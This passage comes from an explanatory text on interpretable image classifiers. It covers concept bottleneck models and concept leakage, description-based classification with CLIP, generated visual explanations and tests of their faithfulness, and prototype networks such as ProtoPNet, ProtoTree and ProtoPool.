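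Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own type of background in training but a different one in the test. This deliberately exaggerated the problem of the wolves in snow. The ordinary network's error rose to 63%, while the joint model's was 48%. Several species share each feature, so during training the feature appears against several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one of them. The bottleneck helped, but the joint model still got about half the birds wrong, so it was still relying heavily on something other than the birds' features.

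The bird labels have the same weakness as the animal table. If most crows in the data had black wings, Koh and colleagues labelled all crows as having black wings. A model trained on such labels can do well by recognising the species and filling in its usual features, which is how a classifier comes to list fur for a hairless cat. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, checked for this with artificial pictures of birds in which they had swapped one of the species' usual features for another. Six types of concept bottleneck model detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although most got 95% or more of the features right on ordinary photographs. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models tend to memorise each species' set of features.

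### Getting the features from a language model

Labelling features by hand is expensive. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, avoided it with a method they call classification by description. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for useful features for distinguishing each class in a photo. They then scored pictures against these features with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP places pictures and texts in the same latent space, so it can measure how well any text fits any picture. The score of class c for picture x is:

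s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x), summed over every description d in D(c)

D(c) is the list of descriptions for class c, |D(c)| is the number of descriptions in the list, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between description d and picture x. The classifier predicts the class with the highest average similarity, and the explanation shows the similarity for each description.

This needs no extra training, and it raised the accuracy of a small version of CLIP on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, from 58.5% to 63.0%. Users can also edit the lists. GPT-3's description of a wedding mostly had the groom in a tuxedo, and adding alternatives such as a kimono or a dashiki made the classifier much better at recognising weddings from other cultures. Menon and Vondrick also added a class for the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, after CLIP was trained. The top ten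 results for the class included all five pictures of the ship in the test set, while a search with the name alone found one.

GPT-3 wrote the lists without seeing any pictures, so it could describe the wrong thing. For the class "Vespa", a make of scooter, it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. It also listed the taste and smell of jackfruit, which a photograph can't show. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead starts from ten pictures of each class. A newer model that can read images describes each picture, which makes a mistake like the wasp unlikely, and a language model then combines the ten descriptions into one.

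### Random words work about as well

Menon and Vondrick say their method shows that a picture got the label "tiger" "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail". This is a claim about which feature the model used. However, CLIP compares the picture with the text "tiger, which has stripes", which contains the class name, so a high similarity could come from the word "tiger" alone.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the descriptions matter by replacing them. The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of pictures, again with a small version of CLIP.

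| Text after the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 58.56% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's features for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m" | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's features for a different class | 55.03% |

Random characters gave the same improvement as real descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each variation of the text puts the class at a slightly different point in latent space, and the average of many points is more reliable than any one of them. In line with this, using only the best-fitting description of each class instead of the average made the classifier slightly worse than using no descriptions. The improvement was also smaller than it first appeared, because CLIP's standard wording, "A photo of a tiger", gave 62.0% accuracy on ImageNet without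 descriptions. GPT-3's features added 1.1 points to that.

Using a different class's features lowered average accuracy, so the content of the descriptions has some effect. But the drop varied a lot between sets of pictures. Accuracy fell from 43% to 34% on satellite images, but hardly changed for 200 species of birds or for breeds of cats and dogs. The classifier therefore can't be relying much on the content of the features to identify those animals.

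Average accuracy doesn't show whether a description affected a particular prediction. GPT-3's features changed more of CLIP's answers than random words did, though many changes were for the worse. Combining the features with random words and a general term for the subject, such as "food", gave the highest average accuracy, 60.2%. So a description may sometimes change the prediction. But users can't tell when this has happened from the similarity scores in the explanation, and a random word like "jmhj" could also have a high score.

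### When a score contains more than its feature

In a concept bottleneck model, a feature's score can reveal the class to the final step even though that step isn't given the class name, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose all the cats and dogs in a collection have whiskers, but the model's whisker score is always 0.97 for cats and 0.93 for dogs. Both scores are accurate, since they round to "yes", but a final step with a threshold of 0.95 can use them to separate the cats from the dogs perfectly.

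One such final step is:

log odds of cat = 200 × (whisker score − 0.95)

With natural logarithms, a cat's score of 0.97 gives log odds of 4 and a probability of 0.98 for "cat". A dog's score of 0.93 gives −4 and a probability of 0.02. The explanation for the cat would be "cat (0.98): it has whiskers", which is true, although the whiskers do not distinguish it from a dog. Now suppose a user sees that the dog clearly has whiskers and corrects its score from 0.93 to 1.00. The log odds rise to 10 and the probability of "cat" rises above 0.9999, so an accurate correction makes the model misclassify a dog it had classified correctly.

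Koh and colleagues had already observed a mild case of this with knee x-rays. When they gave the features very little weight in joint training, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

One measure of leakage, which Alshami and colleagues use, compares the score of a feature with its true value:

leakage = max(0, [I(score; class) − I(true value; class)] / H(class))

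H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before we know anything about the object, and I is how much of that uncertainty knowing a quantity removes. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, knowing the whisker score removes all the uncertainty and knowing the true value removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

Training encourages leakage because small differences in a score barely reduce accuracy on the feature but can greatly improve accuracy on the class. A score trained to predict a feature can still contain other information, which is why one critique is titled *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez attribute leakage to having too few features to determine the class and to using a feature predictor that is too simple. The final step in Koh and colleagues' independent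 version can't learn to exploit small score differences because it is trained on true yes-or-no values, but that version was less accurate on the birds.

Early experiments revealed leakage by using features whose true values couldn't help predict the class. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The pictures included no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both was always no, but the scores still helped predict the class. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded scores were highly accurate on data whose features were uninformative by design. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt examined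 which parts of the input affected each score and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Recent models still have the problem. Alshami and colleagues trained several on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 features, most of them coarse parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true yes-or-no value of every feature got about 12% of the pictures right. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 71% right, although it predicted 99% of the features correctly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true features allow, so about 59 of the 71 percentage points are leakage. A user would find this model's list of parts almost entirely correct, but the list would explain very little of the model's success.

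### Bottlenecks made of random letters

Many newer models combine the two previous designs. A language model supplies the features, an image-text model such as CLIP supplies target scores for them, and a final layer learns to predict the class from the scores. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues replaced the features in such a model with random strings like "yeoxs", and then with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes stayed above 85% both times.

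A classifier can predict from named features because both of its steps, scoring the features and combining those scores into class totals, are linear, which means they only multiply numbers by weights and add them up. If v is the list of numbers that the network has computed from the picture, the feature scores are W₁v and the class totals are W₂W₁v. W₂W₁ is also a table of weights, so the two steps together are equivalent to an ordinary one-step classifier. Using feature scores is like giving a position on a map by how far north-east and north-west it is instead of how far north and east, which changes the numbers but not the position. As long as there are enough features, the final layer can recover the information needed to classify the picture, whatever the features are called.

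Tapli and colleagues added a simple nonlinear operation to the first step, replacing negative numbers with zero, so that the two steps no longer reduce to one. Using random strings instead of sensible features then lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to what must have been about 60%, on a task where guessing would get 1%. The names therefore matter after this change, but much of the accuracy still doesn't depend on them.

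One proposed way to check a list of features before training is to measure how evenly an image-text model spreads its scores over the 100 features that fit best. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, and lower values mean that a few features stand out. For the 100 ImageNet classes, features from GPT-3 scored 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. For birds, even features chosen by people scored 4.31, not far below the 4.49 for Roman law. The image-text model barely distinguished a bird's features from legal vocabulary, which fits Roth and colleagues' finding that swapping the descriptions of bird species made no difference.

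Accuracy is no longer the main obstacle for these models. Tapli and colleagues' version got 96.1% on the 100 ImageNet classes with the best combination of image network and image-text model, and an ordinary linear classifier on the same image network got 96.6%. They say their improved models still need testing for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested an older model of this type by shuffling the feature scores among the training pictures, so that the scores no longer matched the pictures. The model leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the class from the exact values of the scores.

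### Ways to make the features count

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the final step. In the whisker example, 0.97 and 0.93 both become 1, and the difference between cats and dogs disappears. Rounding isn't a complete cure. If the scores were 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs, it would turn a small difference into a large one, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites earlier evidence of weaker leakage through yes-or-no features. But Alshami and colleagues found almost none in the yes-or-no models they tested. Their accuracy results show the cost:

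| Pictures | Yes-or-no features | Graded features | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

For the birds, which have 112 features, rounding barely reduces accuracy. On PartImageNet, yes-or-no models do about as badly as a model given the true features would. This poor performance helps developers see that the list of features is inadequate, which they could miss with graded models because their accuracy is good.

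*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating leakage simply as a defect. When the named features are incomplete, forcing the final step to rely on them alone can make the predictions much worse. This is a good reason to let extra information through when someone mainly needs the right class. However, the explanation still attributes to the named features effects that came from the extra information.

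A compromise is to keep graded scores but penalise the model for storing more information in them than it needs. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained this way became steadily more accurate as the researchers replaced more of the predicted features with true ones. Yes-or-no models also reached high accuracy after many corrections, but they started much lower and improved slowly at first. Accuracy after the first few corrections matters because a busy user will probably correct only one or two features.

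A low leakage score alone doesn't show that a model uses its features. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on the measure described above. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than the features, so its feature scores don't need to carry any extra information.

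Developers can also limit how many features count towards each class. Tapli and colleagues add a penalty for large weights in the final layer, which pushes many weights to or near zero. If only five features have any weight for "cat", a list of five can be complete, whereas the top five of several hundred may account for little of the total score. A strict limit also makes the trick with random strings harder, because five scores can't preserve everything in a list of several hundred numbers. Five scores can still leak information, though, since the whisker example needed only one.

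Alshami and colleagues tested how concentrated the evidence was by deleting features one at a time, starting with the most important. On the birds, yes-or-no models lost accuracy fastest, so a short list of features covers more of what they rely on. The design that lost accuracy slowest represents each feature by a list of numbers, which spreads information about the class widely.

Another approach is to find features that the image network already represents and name them afterwards. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's latent-space numbers from a small set of active units. Each unit ideally stands for one recurring pattern, such as stripes. Developers name a unit by finding the word closest to it in CLIP's latent space. With this approach, they don't have to guess in advance what the image network can detect.

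A learned feature's name is a guess made after the feature is learned. A unit named "whiskers" might respond to any thin pale lines, including dry grass. Alshami and colleagues checked five models with learned features by comparing the parts of pictures that activated each feature. These parts were often not very alike, especially for small features. The features seemed to mix many meanings when an image-reading model described the parts in words, but most seemed to have a single meaning when the researchers grouped the parts by appearance. The result from grouping agreed with earlier studies in which people judged the features.

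## Can a model write down its own list of features?

Concept bottleneck models and classification by description score features first, then use those scores to predict a class. A system can instead write its explanation as ordinary text alongside the prediction, but then the prediction doesn't have to depend on the features in the text. Chatbots that answer questions about pictures usually give this kind of explanation, though the approach existed before them.

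### A second network that writes the reasons

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system of this kind for birds. An existing classifier, which named the right species for 84% of pictures, supplied its predicted class and 8,192 numbers computed from the picture. A second network used these to generate a sentence, one word at a time. For one picture, it generated a sentence identifying the bird as a western grebe because of its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye.

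Hendricks and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation. Introspection explains how a network arrived at its output, for example by citing a filter's high activation. Justification explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it is more useful to people who don't know how the network works, so they weren't trying to show that the network used the features mentioned in an explanation.

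They also wanted an explanation that falls between a description and a definition. A description such as "a large bird with a white neck" fits the grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition lists features typical of western grebes, some of which may not be visible in this picture.

The training data were the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues later used, with five sentences about each. People had written these sentences to describe the birds, not to explain why they belonged to a species. The first part of the training, the relevance loss, measures how well the network predicts each sentence:

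relevance loss = −Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

The w's are the words of a person's sentence, I is the picture and C is the class. At each step the network gives a probability to every word that could come next, and the loss is low if the word the person used got a high probability. This trains the network to write fluent sentences that fit the picture. But a sentence like "this is a white bird with grey wings" can get a low loss even though it fits many species.

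The second part rewards sentences that set the class apart. The network writes a sentence of its own, and a separate sentence classifier, which doesn't receive the picture, estimates the species from the words. The reward is the probability it gives to the correct species:

total loss = relevance loss − λ × average of p(C | sentence)

The number λ sets how much the reward counts. Training makes each sentence the network tries out more likely in proportion to its reward. The sentence classifier identified the correct species for only 22% of the sentences people wrote, possibly because many of them fit several species, but it was accurate enough to train the network.

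Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions. They measured how many phrases each generated sentence shared with people's sentences about the same picture, giving rare phrases more weight. They then compared each one with people's sentences about each of the 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five versions' explanations for 91 pictures from best (1) to worst (5).

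| What the network receives | Reward in training | Overlap with people's sentences | Rank of the correct species | Bird watchers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | No | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Picture only | No | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Picture and class | No | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Picture only | Yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Picture and class | Yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on every measure, although the bird watchers preferred it only slightly, since random rankings would average 3. More surprisingly, the network in the first row, which never received the picture and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, matched people's sentences about the picture slightly better than the network that had only the picture. The bird watchers also preferred its sentences. Its sentence for downy woodpeckers mentioned a red spot on the head, which was visible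 in only one of the paper's two example pictures. Knowing the species is enough to write a convincing list of features, even if the bird in question lacks some of them.

This is the captioning approach from DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, in which Gunning cited Hendricks and colleagues. Neither part of the training favours the features that led the classifier to its answer, and none of the measures in the table tests for them.

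### Features that aren't in the picture

The reward can encourage the network to mention features that aren't visible in the picture, and only the relevance loss counteracts this. The sentence classifier doesn't receive the picture, so "red eye" gets the same reward for a western grebe whether its eyes are visible or hidden.

Hendricks and colleagues showed how the class label affects the network's description by supplying wrong labels. For a picture of a cliff swallow with the correct label, the network mentioned a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. When they changed the label to "painted bunting", a colourful species, it described the same bird as having a red belly and a blue head. This is a serious problem for users who hope to catch errors, because the network can invent features that support a wrong classification.

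*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) adds a critic to filter out such sentences. The earlier system writes 100 candidate sentences for each picture, and a program splits them into phrases such as "red beak". Another network finds the part of the picture that best fits each phrase and scores the fit. The critic combines these results into a score for the whole sentence, and the system outputs the highest-scoring sentence that is also fluent.

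To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues paired correct sentences with altered copies in which, for example, "red head" had become "black head". The loss for each pair was:

loss = max(0, score of altered sentence − score of correct sentence + 1)

The loss reaches zero only when the correct sentence scores at least 1 higher than the altered one. Most of the altered sentence is still true, so the critic can't do well by checking only whether a sentence roughly fits the picture.

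People then checked the results for 2,000 pictures. The share of sentences with no wrong phrases rose from about 52% to about 60% (the paper's table gives 62%). The share of correct phrases barely rose, from 76.6% to 78.0%, so more than a fifth of the features were still wrong. In one case, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described its beak as red.

The critic can also help answer "Why not something else?" The system takes features typical of a rival species and finds the one that fits the picture worst. For example, it generated the explanation that a crested auklet was not a red-faced cormorant because it didn't have a long flat bill. The critic only compares phrases with the picture, so it can make the claim that a feature is present more reliable, but it doesn't test whether the classifier used that feature.

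### Asking one model for the answer and the reasons

A user can now show a photograph to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) and ask what the object is and which features show it. The same network writes the answer and the reasons, but the two aren't necessarily connected. If the model answers first, it writes its reasons with "cat" already in its input, much as the bird system was given the species. If it lists the features first, they can influence the answer, but the model can still use the whole picture and doesn't have to rely on the list.

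Models can be good at naming an object and bad at finding its features, or the reverse. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with downloadable weights on the same bird photographs, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.71 for naming the bird but only 0.36 for locating body parts. Molmo2-8B was the best at identifying a marked body part and above average on traits such as wing colour, but scored 0.33 for naming, fifteenth of the 18. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a cardinal without looking closely, then answer that its wing is red because cardinals are red. They didn't test the leading commercial models or let any model reason before answering.

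A direct way to test whether a model reports the features actually present is to change a familiar object so that knowing its class gives the wrong answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures of 91 animals, each with a leg added, and asked how many legs each animal had. The models were right about 1% of the time for three-legged birds and 2.5% for five-legged mammals. They had scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, but a model can answer "two" for a normal chicken without counting its legs. Across all seven kinds of picture in the test, including logos and flags, accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of the answers fit the normal version or the surrounding pattern.

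Hiding the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings made the usual answer more likely. *CounterCount* (2026) objects that the test's limited edits, high counts and geometric shapes make it hard to distinguish reliance on prior knowledge from ordinary perception errors. The five models are well over a year old, so their scores aren't a good guide to the abilities of the newest models.

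The next generation of models still had this problem. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3, describes a model that reported features a bluebird should have, although the angle of the bird's flight hid them. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to accept a wrong detail when a question mentions it together with things that are in the picture. A list of features can easily mix true and false items in the same way.

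In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) went further and asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without supplying any images. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing any doubt. On six standard tests, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images.

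Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. Using patterns in the questions, it scored higher on a held-out test than every leading vision-language model in the comparison, and more than 10% higher than radiologists. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Like the bird network that received only the class, it could describe plausible visual evidence without access to the picture.

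Suppose a model says an animal is a cat because it has fur, whiskers and slit pupils. A user who can see all three in the picture knows that the list is true, but not whether the model detected those features or wrote down what cats usually have. An unusual feature, such as a missing tail or a notch in the left ear, is better evidence that the model took the list from the picture, because the word "cat" wouldn't suggest it. But the classification may still not have depended on that feature.

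### Changing the features a model cites

A researcher can test that dependence by editing the picture and asking again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. A language model picks a feature from the explanation, and an image editor changes that feature in the picture. In one example from their instructions, a model identifies a man as a doctor by his white coat and stethoscope, and the editor replaces the stethoscope with red headphones. Another language model then judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the change. Five vision-language models scored between 0.44 and 0.67 out of 1 on 120 questions.

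This version required the output to change predictably when a decisive feature changed. But a man in a white coat may still look like a doctor without a stethoscope. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, therefore accept an unchanged answer if the rest of the picture still supports it. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, removing the headlights need not change the answer, but the new explanation must stop citing them. For each edit, the score is:

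score = answer fits the edited picture (0 or 1) × explanation fits it (0 or 1)

The newer test has 300 picture-question pairs covering everyday scenes, driving and spatial relationships. Software also checks that each edit changed mainly the intended part of the picture. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 0.57. After the first edit, answers fitted the new picture 58–71% of the time and explanations only 46–62%, so some models gave an acceptable answer but still cited a feature that was gone. In one failure, an edit replaced a racket's strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

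Two people who judged the same 100 edits agreed on 88 of them, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those. Using a different language model to extract the features and judge the results lowered Gemini's score from 0.60 to 0.54, so a small difference between models' scores means little.

Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence against the explanation, but a pass only as a sign that the test found no inconsistency. This caution is justified because a model could recognise the car from its outline, never use the headlights, and still pass by leaving them out of its second explanation. The score measures whether the model's text changes to match the picture, which is related to whether the model uses the features it lists, but not the same. To learn more about which features it uses, researchers would have to remove the cited features separately and together. If the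 model gives the same answer with all of them removed, something outside the list was enough to produce it.

Two other kinds of tests check whether models report what influences them. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld one kind of input from ten models, asked whether restoring it would change their answers, and then restored it. The models tended to overstate how sufficient their existing evidence was. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) introduced biases that could sway a model's answer and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. The frequency of these mentions varied greatly with the model's training and the type of bias. Sometimes the reasoning pointed to one answer, but the model abruptly switched to the one the bias favoured.

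### A list as an argument to check

A list of features can still be useful if it isn't a record of the computation, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. A bird watcher who sees the grebe's red eye, and knows that similar birds don't have one, has a good reason to accept the label whether or not the classifier used the eye. For this purpose, the listed features need to be present in the object and distinctive of the class.

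He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, turned these two claims into scores:

visual fidelity = details confirmed in the picture / details checked

contrastiveness = P(explanation supports the chosen answer) / Σ P(explanation supports each possible answer)

For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. For contrastiveness, the researchers first hide the possible answers wherever they appear in the explanation, so the word "cat" can't count as evidence for "cat".

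In one example, a model answered that a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its peak. The correct answer was afternoon. The explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity because half its details failed the check, and 0.57 for contrastiveness because it supported "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon". It mentioned the clock but not the time on it, the one detail that would have settled the question.

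The product of the two scores was on average 0.16 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones across three models and three sets of questions. When people judged answers without seeing the pictures, showing them this product next to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points on one set of questions. The scores worked poorly for GPT-4o on photographs taken by blind people, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to valid answers that the dataset counted as wrong. The checker is itself a vision-language model, so it can also make mistakes. Still, the scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones without any information about which features the model had used.

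To check an argument, a reader needs background knowledge as well as the picture. A beginner can confirm that the grebe has a red eye but may not know which other birds have one. Even a sound argument about one picture doesn't reveal errors on others, such as the huskies in snow.

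## How can a classifier compare an image with learned examples?

Some classifiers label new objects by comparing them with stored examples, so the matches they show are steps in the calculation.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) presents an early system of this kind for objects with listed features, such as recipes with their ingredients. The system sorts the objects into groups and describes each group by a prototype, which is one real member, and by the features that matter for that group. One group of recipes had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype, with beer, chili powder and tomato as the important ingredients.

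Developers choose the number of groups and a few settings, such as how closely members should follow their prototype. The model assumes that members of a group mostly copy the prototype's important features and vary freely in the rest. It then searches for the groups, prototypes and important features that fit the data best. Within a group, each value that a feature can take has a weight:

weight = λ × (1 + c) if the feature is important and the prototype has this value

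weight = λ otherwise

Kim and colleagues used λ = 1 and c = 50 for a set of simple drawings of faces. Suppose a face can be green, orange or blue, and the prototype is green. If colour is important in this group, green has a weight of 1 + 50 = 51 and the other two colours have 1 each, so on average 51/53 of the group's faces, or 96%, should be green. If colour isn't important, each colour should make up a third on average. The absence of something can also be an important feature. For handwritten 7s, the model picked out the blank area where a 9 would have its loop. Developers classify objects by feeding each object's mixture of groups into an ordinary classifier.

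Kim and colleagues then asked 24 people to assign recipes to groups, judging only by the ingredients. For half of the 384 questions, they saw the ingredient list of each group's prototype. For the other half, they saw an equally long list of each group's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, an older grouping method. People chose the right group 85.9% of the time with the prototypes and 71.3% with the top ingredients. They took about the same time with both and reported no clear preference.

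So one real example described a group better than a list of typical features, perhaps because the ingredients of a real recipe go together. But participants saw the prototypes without any marks on the important ingredients, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing which features matter would have helped.

### Matching patches of a photograph

A photograph doesn't come with a list of features, so a network has to learn which ones to compare. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced a design for this, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it on CUB-200-2011, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues and Hendricks and colleagues also used. Training requires only a species label for each photograph, with no labels for parts such as beaks or wings.

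An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. Each patch gets a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, which is its position in latent space. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypical parts for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 species, as points in the same space. For each prototype, it measures the distance d to all 49 patches and converts each distance into a similarity:

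similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny number ε keeps the result finite when the distance is 0. With natural logarithms and ε = 0.0001, the similarities are:

| Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.2 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.22 |

Reducing the distance from 2 to 1 adds less than 0.5, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0 adds almost 6, so one nearly exact match can outweigh several loose ones.

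For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so the location of the match and the number of matching patches don't affect the result. For each class, the last layer multiplies each of these similarities by a weight and adds up the results. The invented example below has two prototypes per class instead of ten. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

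| Prototype | Distance to closest patch | Added to "cat" | Added to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's ear | 0.2 | 3.26 | 0 |
| A cat's eye | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0 |
| A dog's nose | 0.5 | 0 | 1.61 |
| A dog's ear | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total | | 4.87 | 2.30 |

Softmax turns these totals into a probability of 0.93 for "cat". The system can then show the animal's ear and eye next to the stored ear and eye. However, the animal matches the dog's nose exactly as well as it matches the cat's eye, so the two matches cancel out. If both were missing, the probability would still be 0.93. A user who sees only the cat prototypes can't know this, but ProtoPNet can also display the scores for the other classes.

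In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the network identified a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head had a similarity score of 6.499 with a stored example of that species' head, and its wing had a score of 4.392 with a stored example of the wing.

Accounts of ProtoPNet differ on whether a match can also count against other classes. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive. In the original paper, however, a prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these weights, the totals in the example would be 3.72 and −0.14, and the probability of "cat" would be 0.98.

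The last stage of training penalises the size of the weights for other classes because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "it's a cat because it isn't a dog". The penalty pushes these weights towards 0 but doesn't rule out negative values, so a prediction may still depend on evidence other than matches with the predicted class. A complete explanation therefore has to include any remaining negative weights.

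### Where the prototypes come from

At the start of training, the prototypes are arbitrary points in latent space. The first stage adjusts them together with the image network to minimise:

loss = error on the class + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

The cluster cost (Clst) is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a picture and any prototype of the picture's own class, averaged over all training pictures. It is low if every cat picture has at least one patch close to at least one cat prototype. The separation cost (Sep) is the same average computed with the prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign in front. It is low if even the closest dog prototype is far from every patch of a cat picture. A prototype that also matches other classes raises the loss through the separation cost, so training favors distinctive prototypes.

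The second stage replaces each prototype with the network's representation of the nearest patch from a training picture of its class. The explanation can then show the stored ear as a patch of a real photograph. To outline the patch, the system draws the smallest rectangle around the 5% of the photograph's pixels where the prototype's activation is strongest.

Moving the prototypes could change the predictions, but Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the guarantee requires a gap of at least 13.9, which softmax converts into odds of about a million to one. It therefore covers only extremely confident predictions.

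The third stage adjusts the final weights and leaves everything else fixed. Elhadri and colleagues point out that two runs can produce different prototypes because training is partly random. Two networks with the same design and training pictures may therefore explain the same prediction with different parts.

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, ProtoPNet doesn't need a vocabulary or feature labels. But the user has to guess which property two matching patches share, and may not see any similarity between them.

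### Fewer parts and shared parts

A complete ProtoPNet explanation for one bird has 2,000 comparisons. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) reduced this number by arranging prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the model, ProtoTree, measures the distance d between one prototype and the closest patch. It then sends the picture to the right with probability e⁻ᵈ and to the left otherwise. The probability of going right is 0.82 for a distance of 0.2 and 0.37 for a distance of 1.

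Each end point of the tree has its own class probabilities. The prediction is their average, weighted by the product of the probabilities along the path to each end point. The most probable path alone gives the same prediction for 99.9% of the birds. An explanation can therefore show a single path, which has about eight comparisons on average and never more than nine. The whole tree has about 200 prototypes. Replacing them with real patches from training images barely changed its accuracy.

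In ProtoTree, taking the left branch means that a part is absent from the image. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. ProtoTree can therefore show evidence from absent features, which a list of shared features leaves out. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) that an explanation may then list only absent features. For example, a sparrow has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, but the same is true of many other species.

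Rymarczyk and colleagues' model, ProtoPool, keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum but lets classes share prototypes. Prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers are both yellow, so ProtoPNet's separation cost discourages a prototype for yellow feathers in either class. In ProtoPool, each class has up to ten slots, and training fills each slot with one prototype from a common pool of 202. Both warbler classes can then use the same prototype for yellow feathers. If that prototype has equal weight in both classes, a match can't separate the two species, but it favours both over birds that aren't yellow.

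ProtoPool also changes how a prototype's score depends on the patches:

focal similarity = highest similarity of any patch − average similarity of all patches

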